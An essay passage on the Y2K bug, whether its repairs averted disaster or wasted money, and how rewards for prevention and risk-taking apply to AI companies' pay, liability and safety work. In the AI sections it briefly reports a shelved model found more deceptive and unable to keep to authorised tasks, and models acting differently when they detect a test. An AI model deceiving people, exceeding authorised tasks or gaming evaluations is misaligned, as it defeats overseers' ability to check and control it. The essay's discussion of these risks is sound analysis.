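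Some faults escaped the repairs. Thomas lists reports of 15 nuclear reactor shutdowns, a stoppage at a pumping station that supplied oil to Istanbul, and a $91,250 bill to a New York customer for a video rental recorded as lasting a century. Most of the failures on his list were minor, and many needed only a restart or a corrected date. A more serious fault affected a program that nine British hospitals used to screen pregnant women for Down's syndrome. From January 2000 it miscalculated the women's dates of birth, and more than 150 of them received wrong results. Some women at high risk were wrongly told that they needed no further tests. The fault was discovered only when a health visitor in Yorkshire noticed an unusual number of babies with the syndrome.

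Columbia Engineering interviewed people who had worked on Y2K. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin said that "all of this invisible work" had averted serious trouble. Peter de Jager, a Canadian programmer whose 1993 article made the danger widely known, said companies had tested their systems hoping to prove him wrong and found that he was right. He also thinks the public record understates the failures, because a bank that announced one would risk a run on its deposits. *Y2K and Believing in Software Practice*, a column for programmers in Communications of the ACM, guessed that 99% of the money spent on fixes was well spent.

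These witnesses had seen the faults themselves, but many had also built careers or businesses on repairing them. A programmer who corrects a date knows that it was wrong, but doesn't necessarily know what would have happened if nobody had corrected it.

### The case that most of the money was wasted

Quiggin argues that most organisations should have chosen "fix on failure", which means repairing faults only after they appear, as people do with most software bugs. He would have reserved advance repairs for the few critical systems that had to run without interruption.

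Quiggin's main evidence comes from places that did little to prepare. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe and poorer countries almost entirely ignored the problem. Yet by the time midnight approached New York, it was clear that Europe was unharmed, and schools and small businesses that had not prepared had few problems when they reopened. The US government's own Y2K council reported relatively few failures among the country's 23 million small businesses. It also cited surveys from before the rollover in which more than 70% of companies said they had already experienced Y2K faults, nearly all of which the public never noticed. Quiggin takes this to mean that "fix on failure", the approach of repairing systems only after they failed, worked.

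Some of the engineers' own figures support him. By Thomas's account, the food company Kraft tested 832 industrial controllers and found that 83 used dates and about three of those would have malfunctioned. At that rate, testing a controller is worth the money only if a failure would cost at least about 250 times as much as the test. A failure may well cost that much in a machine that cooks food for thousands of people, but it is unlikely to in an office microwave, and some organisations tested microwaves as well.

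The security researcher Ross Anderson (1999) reached a similar view in *The Millennium Bug*, three weeks before the rollover. He had helped survey the computers and equipment of Cambridge University, whose more than 100 departments and colleges resembled small and medium-sized businesses. Several devices needed replacing, including radiation counters, burglar alarms and door-entry systems, but none of the faults would have had a serious effect if ignored until January. If an electronic door lock failed, someone could fit a metal one in half an hour. Anderson concluded that small-business owners who were doing nothing were probably behaving rationally.

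Fix on failure works badly when nobody notices the failure, as in the Down's syndrome screening. It can also break down when many machines fail together. In a comment on Quiggin's later essay *Y2K*, an engineer who had worked on laboratory software replied that blood samples spoil and urgent tests pile up while a laboratory waits for repairs. Quiggin agrees that such systems needed repairs in advance, but he complains that programmers rarely consider the time and money that everyone else wasted.

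### Did other people's repairs protect the unprepared?

The usual reply to the Italian example is that Italy benefited from other countries' work. According to an article in The Conversation, suppliers distributed software patches worldwide, so the people who prepared protected those who did not. Anderson's survey offers some support for this. Cambridge's expensive scanners would have failed without patches, which the manufacturers supplied in time. His finding that the remaining faults were harmless did not cover the ones that suppliers had already fixed.

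Quiggin has two answers to the argument that patches written in America saved Italy. First, they could not have done so if the danger lay in vast numbers of devices that somebody had to check one by one. Second, if they did save Italy, Australia should have waited for them too. The first answer is strong against the more extreme warnings about embedded chips, but weaker for ordinary business software, which a supplier could correct once for all its customers. The second may show that Australia overspent, but not that the threat was false, because somebody still had to write the patches.

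Italy also did more to prepare than its reputation suggests. Thomas cites estimates that it spent $2.5 billion on Y2K in 1999, or $97 per telephone line, compared with $195 in the United States. The difference over the whole decade was probably larger, since the Americans had started earlier. Even so, Italy is better evidence that a cheaper programme would have been enough than that no programme was needed.

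A proper evaluation might have settled much of this, but Quiggin found no serious attempt to compare costs with benefits in Australia's 17-page official account of its programme or in the American one, which ran to about 30 pages. He blames incentives. Managers who recommended fixing systems only when they failed would get little thanks for the savings and might be blamed or sued if anything broke. Recommending full repairs was safe, because a quiet New Year would look like success.

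These incentives are the reverse of those facing Taleb's legislator, whom voters punish for taking precautions. They differ because everyone had heard of Y2K and knew its date, so anyone who neglected it would have been easy to blame. Prevention can evidently attract too much money when people already expect the disaster.

Afterwards neither side got much recognition. Twenty-five years later, Quiggin described the outcome for sceptics like himself as "vindication, but no credit". De Jager complained that people called the programmers "fear mongers, charlatans, and scam artists". A sceptic who correctly says a precaution is unnecessary has the same difficulty as someone who prevents a disaster, because neither can show what would have happened without the precaution.

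### What a quiet New Year proves

The unprepared matter so much because what happened to them is evidence of whether the threat was real. Suppose someone in 1999 gives even odds that the threat is real, and that without repairs a real threat causes disaster 80% of the time while a false alarm never does. In 100 such cases, 50 threats are real, of which 40 end in disaster and 10 pass quietly by luck. The 50 false alarms also pass quietly. Only 10 of the 60 quiet cases involve a real threat, so a quiet outcome without repairs lowers the probability that the threat was real from 50% to about 17%.

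Someone who sees a quiet New Year and forgets about the repairs makes this calculation and lowers their estimate from 50% to 17%. But if the repairs were fully effective, all 100 cases would have passed quietly, so the quiet outcome is no evidence either way and the estimate should stay at 50%. Because a quiet New Year cannot raise the estimate either, the engineers cannot use it to show that their repairs prevented anything.

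For a place that made no repairs and received no patches, the probability that the threat was real is 17%. If shared patches had halved the place's risk, a real threat would have passed quietly in 30 cases out of 50, and the probability would be 30 out of 80, or about 38%.

| Situation | Chance of a quiet outcome if the threat is real | Probability that the threat was real, after a quiet outcome |
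|---|---|---|
| No repairs and no shared patches | 20% | 17% |
| No local repairs, but shared patches halve the risk | 60% | 38% |
| Fully effective repairs | 100% | 50% |

A second quiet country would reduce the 17% to about 4% if its luck were independent of the first country's. But countries used much of the same software and received the same patches. If the patches were fully effective, we would learn no more from a hundred quiet countries than from one.

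Even if the threat was real, the money may have been badly spent. On the figures above, doing nothing carried a 40% chance of disaster, so spending $300 billion to remove the whole risk was worthwhile if a disaster would have cost more than $750 billion. But if spending $100 billion on critical systems would have removed nine-tenths of the risk, the other $200 billion reduced the chance of disaster by only four percentage points, and was worthwhile only if a disaster would have cost more than $5 trillion. The repairs could therefore have averted a disaster, as the engineers say, even if most of the spending was wasted, as Quiggin says.

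### Telling prevention from a false alarm

The most useful comparison would be with organisations that neither made repairs nor received patches. Programs that companies had written for themselves come closest, because no outside supplier would have corrected them. An evaluation in January 2000 could have looked for the ones that nobody had repaired. Drosten had this kind of comparison in mind when he complained that Germans were not looking at New York or Spain.

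Sometimes a chance event provides the comparison. Anderson recalls computer suppliers warning that the average firm could not survive for long without its computers. In the early 1990s, a bomb in the Bishopsgate district of London destroyed the systems of hundreds of firms, but reportedly none went out of business. This made him sceptical of the more extreme Y2K predictions. However, suppliers elsewhere can still help after a bomb in one district, and they might not be able to after a worldwide failure.

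Tests before the event can establish that a fault exists. In a blog post, *Mini Y2K on the way* (2005), Quiggin dismissed reports of such tests as anecdotes because unprepared countries had no trouble. This was too hasty, since Chrysler's chairman himself described his plant's failure, and a fault can be real without causing a national disaster. It is harder to establish what the faults would have led to if they had not been fixed. The Swedish reactor shut down, which is the safe response when a reactor's computers fail, but there is no safe way for an anti-aircraft missile to fail during an attack.

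Near misses help with that question because they show what an unrepaired fault does. At 4 a.m. on January 1, 2000, the instruments that report runway visibility at British airfields had a different date from their master computer and shut down. Thomas says there was no danger, because the weather was fine and nobody was flying that morning. In fog on a working day, the same fault could have disrupted flights. The space-mission experiment found that people tend to count near misses as successes, so investigators need to record them before everyone forgets.

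Smaller failures before the deadline are also informative. Quiggin cites a forecast by the consultancy Gartner that 35% of Y2K failures would occur during 1999, which implies about twice as many in 2000. Since no critical system had failed in 1999, he argues that the best estimate for 2000 was zero. This evidence was reassuring but not that strong. If three independent critical failures had been due in 2000, Gartner's ratio would imply an average of 1.6 in 1999, with a 20% chance of none. According to Columbia Engineering, Thomas was also reassured that failures weren't multiplying as the date approached, but he stored dried food and filled his baths with water just in case.

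Recorded forecasts prevent people from adjusting their story afterwards. In July 1998 Anderson gave Britain a 5% chance of serious national disruption, a 15% chance of lesser but significant disruption, a 60% chance of indirect disruption through business failures abroad, and a 20% chance of no measurable economic damage. According to Archives of IT, the consultancy Forrester predicted serious failures in critical systems at 300 of the world's largest corporations. Australia's Treasury was calmer. The Canberra Times' *Treasury's call for calm was lost in Y2K clamour* reports that the department considered a loss of business and consumer confidence the greatest immediate threat.

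A forecast of disaster may fail because people heeded it and made repairs, so forecasts about people who don't prepare are the most informative. In November 1999 the British body Taskforce 2000 advised travellers to avoid Italy, Germany and several other countries for five weeks around the New Year. Quiggin and his fellow sceptics predicted that almost nothing would happen, even in countries that had done little to prepare. They were right about those countries, but neither forecast addressed what would have happened if nobody anywhere had written any patches.

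## AI: credit for safety work and pay for taking risks

Both halves of Taleb's argument apply to artificial intelligence. Many experts fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The companies building it employ people to prevent that, but they are making their staff rich before anyone knows whether those efforts have worked.

### Fortunes before the outcome

*AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) cites an estimate from the news site The Information that early employees and investors of the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic sold $14 billion of shares privately in the five years to June 2026. OpenAI arranged at least eight such sales, which brought its employees more than $9 billion. Anthropic, a younger company, arranged its first in May 2025.

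Anthropic then listed on the stock market on November 19, 2026, at $83 a share. Anthropic (2026) reported that existing shareholders sold 23,648,646 shares in the offering, for about $1.96 billion. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026), the sellers were the seven founders, who received about $280 million each. The shares opened at $111.50 and had fallen to $81.91 by November 24, a 27% loss for anyone who bought at the opening. The founders had sold at the fixed offering price.

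Other insiders, including employees, could sell up to 315 million shares from the first trade. At $83 each, those shares were worth $26 billion, nearly twice the five-year total for both companies. Employees don't have to report their sales, so nobody outside knows how many shares they sold. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026) put the average value of options and restricted stock at $43.9 million for each of about 5,300 employees. To own all of it, they would have to pay about $5.2 billion to exercise the options and stay at the company long enough to earn the restricted stock, which made up about $85 billion of the total.

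OpenAI has postponed its own listing. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that "given everything happening with safety" it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Weak investor demand may be another reason. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI also cut the amount it hoped to raise privately from $30 billion to $20 billion because investors showed less interest than it expected.

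Like the bonuses of Taleb's banker, these sales bring in money before any loss occurs. But Anthropic's founders sold only a little over 1% of their holdings. Each still has shares worth about $19 billion and would lose most of that if the company failed. Each has also pledged to give away 80% of the stock, though the pledges aren't legally binding. Shares still have the weakness they had for bank chiefs in 2008, which is that they expose their owners to the company's losses but not to everyone else's.

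### Could pay depend on safety?

The founders' restricted stock vests quarterly for as long as they stay at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly* (Gerut, 2026). None of the terms Gerut describes depend on safety. SpaceX tied Elon Musk's awards to its market value and to goals that include a colony on Mars, so a board can attach unusual conditions to pay.

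A safety condition would be harder to write. Suppose an award paid out only if ten years passed without a catastrophe. An executive whose decisions created a 1% chance of catastrophe in that time would still have a 99% chance of receiving the award, so the condition would barely affect those decisions. Rewarding particular precautions would work better, but someone would have to choose them well.

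Some companies outside the AI industry put AI goals into executive pay, mostly to encourage the use of AI. *AI in Incentive Plans*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes a financial firm that rewards milestones in AI governance as well as in adoption and deployment. Of the companies the paper identified, 28% consider AI when they assess individual executives, for example by looking at how well those executives have led AI projects.

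Anthropic relies partly on people who have no money at stake. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before listing, describes a Long-Term Benefit Trust whose "financially disinterested" trustees can elect a majority of the board. The trustees have no free option, because they don't profit from risky decisions, but they have no skin in the game either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust looks better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety.

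### Damage too large to pay for

Lawsuits could make companies care about harm to outsiders, but only up to the amount they can pay. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in late November, plans to release a model with a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. The company can lose no more than $1.5 trillion, so its own expected loss is $1.5 billion. If a safety measure costing $5 billion would remove the danger, society should want the company to pay for it, but shareholders would be better off if it didn't.

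Economists call such a company judgment-proof because it can't pay for the harm it might cause, so the threat of having to pay doesn't fully deter it. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, calls the AI version of this problem extreme, because after a large enough catastrophe there may be nobody left to sue or to pay.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed that courts collect some of the money earlier. When an AI system causes a smaller accident of a kind linked to an uninsurable catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk. Suppose the model above also has a 10% chance of causing a $100 million accident through the same fault. To make up the missing $8.5 billion of expected liability, the court would have to award $85 billion after that accident, or 850 times the actual harm.

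Trout doubts that this would work. Such damages have no precedent and may violate the constitutional right to due process. Accidents that reliably indicate catastrophic risk may be hard to find, and courts would differ in their estimates of the connection. A company facing such uncertain penalties might decide that lawyers were a more reliable investment than safety research. The example supports this worry, since a company could save far more by persuading a jury that the accident was unrelated to catastrophic risk than by contesting the $100 million.

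*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) recommends copying the nuclear power industry for disasters that are very large but still insurable. Developers would be liable up to a limit, without proof of fault, and would have to carry insurance. The premium would turn an uncertain future loss into a bill due now. This matters because the most successful developers are probably those who most underestimate the danger, a form of the winner's curse. Insurers would also inspect the companies and study how accidents could happen. One nuclear insurer requires its members to join a safety body. That body once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by telling the board and the regulator about warnings he had ignored.

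The liability Trout proposes would cover events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe as well as those that did. Developers would therefore have to pay for near misses, which people judging the imaginary space mission treated as successes. Trout suggested in 2024 that raising the limit on liability far above $200 billion would probably not make developers more careful. That argument is weaker now that Anthropic is worth more than seven times that amount. In the example above, a $200 billion limit would reduce Anthropic's expected liability from $1.5 billion to $200 million.

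For uninsurable risks, Trout proposes that the government charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on a survey of how dangerous experts think the model is. Developers would take part in the survey, but the government could ignore a company's answers when calculating that company's fee. Each company would then have no reason to hide dangers it shares with its rivals. A scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would pay respondents more for answers that prove more common than other respondents predicted, which under certain conditions makes honesty the best strategy. The fees would help pay for safety research.

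| Rule | Company's expected cost from the release | Would it pay $5 billion to remove the danger? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | $1.5 billion | No |
| Liability limited to $200 billion | $0.2 billion | No |
| Punitive damages for related accidents | $10 billion | Yes |
| Government fee equal to expected damage | $10 billion | Yes |

The government fee reverses Taleb's free option, because the company pays for the risk in the quiet years. But the fee works only if the experts estimate the risk accurately. If they put the chance of disaster at 1% instead of 0.1%, the fee rises to $100 billion, and if they put it at 0.001%, the fee is $100 million and the company again does nothing. Nobody could tell from a quiet year which estimate was right. For the worst cases, the fee is a tax on danger rather than insurance, since a government could not compensate anyone after human extinction.

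### Who gets credit for caution

Investors can see the costs of safety measures at AI companies. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that safeguards against theft of its models had delayed training by more than a month, EconoTimes reported. Dina (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO* that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, about $2 billion, came from customers who, as it later discovered, had been violating its rules on use or their contracts. In late summer the company began to enforce those rules more strictly, and it thinks this will slow its growth. Not all of those violations were dangerous, but Anthropic's accounts show the lost revenue and not any theft or misuse it prevented.

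Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to pay for safety. If he is right, the company may have expected investors to see caution as a cost, much as the airlines saw cockpit doors.

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model and let people who defend computer systems use it early. Some observers praised the decision, but Altman called it "fear-based marketing". Anthropic thus received both credit and suspicion before anyone could judge the precaution's effect, whereas Taleb's legislator got no credit for his law, even in his obituary.

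That November, CyberScoop reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. This supports the warning that AI would help attackers, but it doesn't show that restricting Mythos prevented anything. The attackers were using cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models, and the centre said that good security practice would stop nearly all of the attacks it had seen. Altman's remark is also weak evidence, because a company can profit from a true warning. A more useful test would compare defenders who had early access with similar organisations that didn't, and count how many of the flaws found with Mythos were later exploited on unpatched computers.

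OpenAI had test results to support its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in September that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. A legislator on September 10, 2001, had no such results to show voters. But, as when Chrysler turned its clocks forward, the tests revealed a fault and not how it would have affected customers. OpenAI's fundraising fell short that autumn, so investors didn't visibly reward the decision, though their reluctance may have had nothing to do with the shelved model.

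In October OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation found the three had broken its rules on sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was his job. The three also feared that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

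Outsiders can't tell from the two accounts which one is right. If the researchers are right, their case is worse than the one Taleb describes, because his legislator suffers when voters don't know what he prevented, while these three would have suffered for informing people. If OpenAI is right, the case has little to do with rewards for prevention. Either way, colleagues who believe the researchers may become less willing to report problems.

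### How safety work does get rewarded

The leading AI companies pay safety researchers well and can give them stock. Chris Olah, an Anthropic founder known for research on what happens inside neural networks, holds nearly the same stake as the other six founders. But the stock's value depends on the share price, so a researcher who argues for delaying a profitable model may be arguing against her own financial interest.

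Public grades avoid this problem and don't require anyone to identify a disaster that was averted. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas. Its grade was only a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The index also found that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments, which the prospect of a good ranking evidently wasn't enough to prevent.

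Companies have also given outside evaluators more access. Anthropic announced in October that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations. These evaluators can record dangers that a company finds and removes, which would provide evidence for giving credit later. However, both companies can redact some of what the evaluators publish. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that people distrust some evaluators because of their close ties to the industry and a shared pool of funders.

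Critics can also gain influence. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since given invited talks about his research to current employees of AI companies. The researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning, and Altman partly had the resulting concern in mind when he called a listing ill-advised. But these critics are getting attention for warning about a disaster, which is easier to see than preventing one.

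### Two uses of Y2K

People on both sides of the argument about AI risk cite Y2K, and there is some evidence for each side's view of it. A post on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, recommends Martyn Thomas's account of the repairs and treats Y2K as a model of successful prevention. Kenneth Smith, writing in November 2026, cites it as proof of a scare. John Mueller, the critic of counter-terrorism spending, had also written about alarmism that September.

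The comparison with Y2K is limited because AI has no set date on which to check for disaster. With Y2K, people could see overnight whether places that had made no repairs and received no patches ran into trouble. Suppose someone gives even odds that AI is dangerous, and that if it is, the chance of catastrophe is 5% a year. After five years without a catastrophe, the probability that it is dangerous has fallen only to about 44%. In the earlier example of a place without repairs or patches, the probability of danger fell to 17% after one quiet New Year. Five quiet years of AI will therefore do little to settle the disagreement between sceptics, who will call them another false alarm, and worriers, who will say that the danger lies ahead.

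Y2K also had a known repair, which programmers could test by turning the clock forward. No one has an equivalent repair for AI, and testing is harder because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Mills reports that models are showing less of how they reach their answers and that thousands of partly autonomous AI agents would be very difficult to audit in real time.

An organisation unprepared for Y2K was also less of a danger to outsiders than a careless AI company could be. Italy could benefit from American patches, and if its own systems had failed, most of the damage would have been in Italy. An AI company can also benefit from copying its rivals' safety research, but if it ignores that research, its model could harm people everywhere. So "fix on failure", which was probably sensible for a small business in 1999, suits a chatbot's minor errors much better than a failure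 nobody could repair.

### Where Taleb's argument fits badly

A danger that many people predict is not a Black Swan in Taleb's sense. His legislator had no specific threat to point to. AI researchers have described theirs for years, so they are more like the Y2K programmers, who had large budgets beforehand but risked ridicule afterwards. An AI accident of a kind nobody had described could still be a Black Swan, and whoever happened to prevent it would go unrewarded, like the legislator.

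The pay argument also changes when the catastrophe is global. Taleb's banker keeps his bonus after a disaster, but an AI founder would have no use for $280 million after human extinction. The founder has skin in the game because he would die too, yet this may deter him surprisingly little. If he accepts a 1% chance of extinction, he takes a 1% risk with his own life, but the expected toll among eight billion people is 80 million deaths. He may also believe that his rivals would create most of the danger without him. If they would impose a 9% risk anyway and his company raises it to 10%, staying out of the race lowers his own risk by only one percentage point.

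The risk won't deter founders who think it is negligible, and by Trout's reasoning they are the most likely to lead the industry. In a smaller disaster, such as an attack that shuts down power in one country, the founders could be safe elsewhere with their money. Taleb's argument about pay then applies with little change.

AI also produces more evidence than a hijacking that never happened, because companies run tests and governments count attacks. Trout cites a monitor kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as evidence of a sharp rise in AI-related incidents. People who prevent such incidents from recurring can compare the numbers before and after, like the doctor who vaccinates ten thousand children. But a company may reduce everyday failures, and deserve credit for it, without making a catastrophe less likely. Someone who does make a catastrophe less likely may not change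 the incident counts at all.
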